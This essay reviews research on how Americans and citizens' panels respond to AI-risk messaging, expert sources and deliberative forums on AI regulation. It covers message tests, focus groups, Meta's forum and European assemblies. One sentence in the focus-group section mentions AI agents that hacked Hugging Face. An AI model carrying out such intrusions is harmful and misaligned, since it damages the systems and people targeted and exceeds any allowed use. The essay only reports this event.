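Campaigners for AI regulation disagree about whether to talk about extinction or more familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Appeals to consensus, or to what other people think, worked less well than plain statements of risk.

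This method measures which messages people pick out, and a message that is less compelling than another can still change minds. The study did not measure people's opinions before and after they read the messages. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the whole theme's result, as seems to have happened with mental health.

Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from AI's present harms. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people remained just as alert to AI's existing problems after reading apocalyptic warnings.

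AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar, before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

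The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, but this is weak evidence against using experts as messengers. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking is very uncertain. A reader who commented on the results also suggested a simple explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, while the median respondent had started at 11%, so a typical respondent who trusted the experts completely would have lowered her estimate.

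Real events may persuade people more than expert warnings do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to scripts they heard. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and catastrophic risk became much more believable to both groups.

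Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the improvement may not be due to the story alone. Also, the speakers in the first script were executives, whom Americans trust much less than scientists. The groups supported specific rules, such as government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want those rules may not need to persuade people about extinction.

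### Saying one trusts a source and being moved by it

Stated trust predicted very little in the experiment on AI and the environment. For the bad news about the environment, a news outlet's text had slightly more effect than a scientist's, by 2 points. In Edelman's 2025 poll, 53% of Americans trusted scientists who study AI and 40% trusted journalists who cover technology. If a text moved only people who trust its source, a scientist's text should have had about a third more effect than a journalist's, which would be a gap of about 8 points for the bad news.

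One possible reason is that the texts contained facts and arguments, which readers could judge without knowing who wrote them. Readers may also have paid little attention to the name at the top of a text. And people who don't trust journalists in general may still believe a particular news story, especially if they have no firm view on its subject.

The earlier example of how trust changes support for rules assumed that a source persuades only those who trust it. If sources persuade people about equally whether or not they are trusted, the result of that calculation depends only on the message and the number of people who hear it. Trust could still affect which messages people hear, since people choose whom to follow and talk to. Experiments remove that choice by showing everyone the text.

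People are also poor judges of how much a message has changed their views. Wilson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot in which 79% of respondents said that three minutes of information had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal rules. In the AI Impacts test, which compared answers before and after, most people's estimates did not change. The two used different materials, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless some people overstated how far they had been persuaded. AI Impacts also included a sham argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

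Little is known about how long these effects last, because the experiments on AI mostly measured opinion minutes after the message. If the 0.21-point rise in support for regulation in the experiment by Palm and colleagues halved every week, it would shrink to about 0.01 points within a month. Researchers have also asked whether consensus messages change what people believe, or whether people just repeat the number they were given or the answer they think the experimenter wants. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* concludes that consensus messages about climate change do correct misperceptions, but this is a change in knowledge rather than in policy views.

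Outside experiments, people also hear counterarguments. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under its arguments, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Experiments that use a one-sided text will therefore tend to overstate the effect of a warning in public debate. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning the power to persuade into real influence may be harder than experiments suggest.

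A better test of peers would use actual friends. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends and randomly decide whether one hears a warning about AI from the other in conversation, or the same warning from a university researcher. They would measure support for specific rules beforehand, straight afterwards and a month later, and ask at the start how much each person trusts each source.

The necessary size follows from the earlier results. Answers on regulation in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 47 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two speakers, researchers need about

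n = 2 × (2.8 × 47 / d)²

people in each group. For a difference of 5 points, which is about the whole effect of a warning in that experiment, n is about 1,400. For 3 points it is about 3,850. A survey with different names above a text could reach these numbers fairly cheaply, but thousands of pairs of friends would be expensive to recruit, which may be why nobody seems to have done it.

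## What changes when people hear experts and one another

Survey experiments test people alone, but in ordinary life people also talk about AI and hear from more than one expert. Governments, companies and universities have tried to recreate this by bringing randomly chosen people together to learn about AI, question specialists and discuss it. On average, participants end up more positive about AI, but many still ask for rules. Few of these events measured support for regulation both before and after, and none appears to have measured whether trust in friends, neighbours or scientists changed.

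### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses these polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's views, describes the steps:

1. The organisers survey a random, representative sample.
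2. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, which set out the arguments on each side.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the survey again.

Some polls add a control group, whose members answer both surveys but do not attend. The effect of taking part is then

(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where P is the participants' average answer, C is the control group's, and the small numbers mark the first and second survey.

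Comparing participants with a control group can change the estimated effect of a forum a good deal. In the German part of a 2023 forum, participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if users don't know they are talking to one, fell by 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Support also fell by 0.50 points in the control group, whose members did not attend the forum. The estimated effect of taking part was therefore only −0.19 points, which could easily be due to chance.

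Citizens' panels and assemblies are usually smaller than deliberative polls and last longer. Participants write their own recommendations instead of rating a fixed list of proposals, and there is rarely a control group.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, ran the 2023 forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals by video, while 1,108 others served as control groups. Meta chose the four countries. According to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them.

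The forum covered the design of chatbots, such as whether they should have a humanlike personality or discuss offensive topics. It did not cover what governments should require, so its results can show how people's views of AI change, but not whether they want more regulation afterwards.

The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in all four countries. In the US it went from 49.8% to 54.4%, and in Spain from 65.8% to 74.6%. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control groups on the proposals but not on this question, so some of the rise may have happened without the forum.

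The proposals closest to a rule were about whether chatbots may use a person's past conversations. The table shows the effect of taking part, in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.99 | +0.51 |

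All of these are statistically significant except the German ones. Participants became less willing to accept the practice without safeguards and more willing to accept it with them. If people respond to AI in general the same way, learning more about it could make them more comfortable with it and more insistent on conditions.

Most opinions hardly changed. Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons with the control groups, one for each of 36 proposals in four countries. Of these, 30 were significant, compared with about 7 expected by chance. The German comparisons are less reliable than the others because the two German groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began.

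Later forums have kept to product design. In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six companies as partners (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft), while academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. A forum on glasses and other wearable devices with AI also had a company partner and focused on a product, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

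### When rules are on the agenda

The deliberative poll most directly about regulation took place in October 2025. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. The lab's summary describes the design but does not include the results, which are left to a separate report.

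A poll of this size can detect only large changes. If half of each group supports a rule, comparing the final answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points between the national groups, or about 26 points between the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be more precise, but would probably still miss an effect of three or four points, like those of warnings in the single-message experiments.

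The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method, in which people hear both sides but don't talk to one another. In July and August 2025, it gave 1,202 American adults briefings and arguments for and against various rules. Experts from each side had reviewed the material, according to its report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Participants rated the arguments for regulation higher than those against, which included the claim that companies can deal with risks faster than the government.

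After reading the briefing, 79% of people in the University of Maryland survey wanted AI programs that make decisions about people to pass a government test before use, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans (84%) were about as supportive as Democrats (81%). The survey did not ask for people's views before the briefing, so it can't show how many changed their minds. But a 2026 Quinnipiac poll that presented no arguments found 86% support for independent safety standards. Although the questions differ, people still seem to support testing AI after hearing the case against it.

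*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop in Taiwan where participants in vTaiwan, a public consultation project, rated statements about AI regulation before and after a discussion. The paper scores agreement as 1 / (1 + s), where s is the standard deviation of the answers, so a higher score means more similar answers. On whether AI developers must be accountable for harm caused by AI content, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.47, which means the standard deviation fell from about 1.27 to 1.13, or by roughly a tenth. Views on whether the market should deal with AI's impact on industry were firmer, and only 30% of participants changed their answer.

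### Citizens' panels in Europe

The Belgian foreign ministry organised a panel of 60 people, drawn by lot, for Belgium's 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU. They met over three weekends to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, and chose the themes themselves. They also tried out or watched 15 applications of AI. They answered the same questions on a scale from 1 to 5 at the start and end. The table draws on the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

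| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

(The organisers call the change in trust in AI a rise of 26%. It is 46% of the starting score, or 30% of the length of the scale.)

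If individual changes had a standard deviation of about one point, chance could move the average change among 60 people by about 0.25 points either way. The changes in trust in institutions are smaller than that, and the others are much larger. But without a control group, nobody knows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

The panel had no survey question about support for regulation, but its recommendations included many rules. Participants suggested considering a minimum age for some AI applications, labels on AI-made works and a tax on robots. They also warned that AI could cause unemployment, although their average rating of AI as a threat to jobs had fallen by almost half. People can apparently become less worried about a technology and still want rules for it.

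In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Davies (2024) found that many of the Belgian panel's messages resembled those of a British panel from November 2023. Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, ran the British panel, so the comparison is not neutral.

In Switzerland, 40 people spent four days in November 2025 discussing AI in general. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the event and paid for it together with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that participants viewed AI significantly more favourably by the end. They also proposed a federal office for AI, legislation with an independent body to audit compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

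Some other panels had narrower subjects. A German citizens' jury met in four places between September and November 2024 to discuss how AI research can respect both social values and scientific freedom, according to *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research*. In Norway, a deliberative poll with a control group covered three possible uses of AI by the state: placing refugees, helping people on welfare into work, and deciding parole. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, found that participants became more supportive of using AI in such decisions. The Research Council of Norway funded the project, according to NORCE's project website, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*.

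### Toward the experts or toward one another?

None of these events published the experts' own answers to the survey, so it is impossible to measure directly whether participants moved closer to the experts' views. Pew's comparison suggests that they did in one sense, because AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is, and participants became more hopeful.

Views of AI improved at four events, which were paid for or run by Meta, the Belgian government, a Norwegian research council and a Swiss university. The agendas explain this better than company funding does, because only Meta is a company and all four events were largely about what AI can do for people and how to manage it.

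An event about extinction, by contrast, raised people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard event, which consisted of a talk and a two-sided conversation. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change). The audience was already unusually worried, so the size of the shift may not apply to the general public, but its direction fits the idea that people's views move toward the event's main focus.

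There is also some evidence that participants' views converge. In Meta's forum, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally ended up with closer views, and views in the Taiwanese workshop became more alike. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that moderated discussion between people with different views seems to reduce polarisation even on highly contested issues. But in Brazil, chatbot users and non-users disagreed more after the forum than before about whether chatbots may give offensive answers.

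People who read the same briefing and hear the same experts may reach similar conclusions, so converging views don't prove that people listened to each other. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a briefing only, a briefing and experts, a briefing and discussion, or all three. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether experts or fellow citizens change more minds about regulation.

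Trust in ordinary people's judgement rose. The Belgian panel's score for citizens drawn by lot went up by 0.6 points. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports on a series of online dialogues about AI policy held in 2023. In every dialogue, the share of participants who thought the public has useful insight into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions increased. But these questions are about whether citizens can contribute to policy, not whether people believe what a neighbour says about AI. People who have just given up several weekends to a panel also have a reason to think panels are worthwhile.

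### Who takes part and who writes the briefing

Organisers start with a random or balanced sample, but most of the people they contact never take part. For the Swiss assembly, EPFL wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 (2.5%) were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 of them took part. The organisers corrected for education, but only 8% of the final group placed themselves on the right, compared with 11% of those who answered the questionnaire.

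The panel's organisers could not correct for traits they had not measured. People who distrust scientists are probably less likely to answer a letter from a university and spend two weekends there, so the panel may be weak evidence of how such people respond to experts. The same problem affects larger forums. About 9% of the people whom YouGov first interviewed for Meta's forum took part. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups of an Indian deliberative poll on AI completed the second survey.

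Small-group discussion also makes the numbers less informative than they look, because people in the same group influence each other. If each group has m members whose answers have a correlation of r, then n participants provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent people. With 202 participants in groups of ten and a modest r of 0.05, that is about 139.

The choice of speakers and materials could affect results even if all the information presented is accurate. In Switzerland, an EPFL professor gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. One of the 20 proposals called for long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but a host can also influence people who consider it neutral.

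*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that deliberative polls are also limited because they estimate what the public would think after careful study, not what it thinks now, and because participants still have to choose among options that somebody else wrote. After the event, the participants are no longer typical of the public. In the American part of Meta's forum, the share who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. DDI's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* says a British report has recommended a standing citizens' assembly. The members of such an assembly would become even less typical unless they changed regularly.

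### What people think their neighbours want

Most people never attend a panel, so they have to guess what others think about AI. They may guess wrong, which could matter as much as whether they trust their neighbours. In the earlier invented example, 60 of the 80 people who trusted their friends had friends who were worried about AI, and support for rules rose by 4 points. If 20 of those 60 wrongly believe their friends are relaxed, 40 people think their friends are worried and 40 think they are relaxed. The two influences cancel out and the 4-point rise disappears, although nobody's trust or opinion has changed.

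No published study appears to have asked people to estimate how many others worry about AI or want it regulated, and then compared their guesses with the actual numbers. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It surveyed 1,004 Americans, found that people tend to expect more benefit from ChatGPT for themselves than for others, and examined how such gaps relate to views on regulating ChatGPT. But expecting others to benefit less is a belief about how AI affects them, not about what they think of it.

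The best evidence on misjudged opinions comes from climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but 80–90% underestimated how common such support and concern were. On average they underestimated support by nearly half, so they took a clear majority for a minority. One of the researchers told Scientific American that they had expected a fairly large error, but not one this large (*Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*).

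Americans could easily make the same mistake about AI. Support for many AI rules is just as high, so people who don't know what others think and guess 50% will underestimate it. That error would be unsurprising because it reflects only ignorance. The climate study's result needed explaining because people guessed well below half. To find out whether something similar happens with AI, researchers should check whether the average guess falls below 50%, not just below the true figure.

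There are also reasons to expect a smaller error. Climate policy has divided the parties for decades, and an American may think of vocal opponents when asked what the country wants. An analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center said that demand for AI regulation "is not a partisan issue", so there is no equally familiar group of opponents. The public debate over AI is also more recent, and surveys showing majority support for rules have had wide coverage. But the most prominent voices on AI are company executives and politicians, whose views may not reflect what neighbours think.

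Even if people underestimate support for AI rules, correcting them may not change much, just as telling people about scientific agreement on climate change did little to change their views on policy.

A survey could test this cheaply by asking people whether they want more regulation of AI and how many out of 100 Americans they think do. Researchers would then tell a random half of the sample the true figure before asking everyone about specific rules. Guesses about neighbours are harder to check, because a neighbourhood may differ from the country, so researchers would have to survey the neighbours too. Pairs of friends would be easier to study, since each could give their own view and guess the other's.
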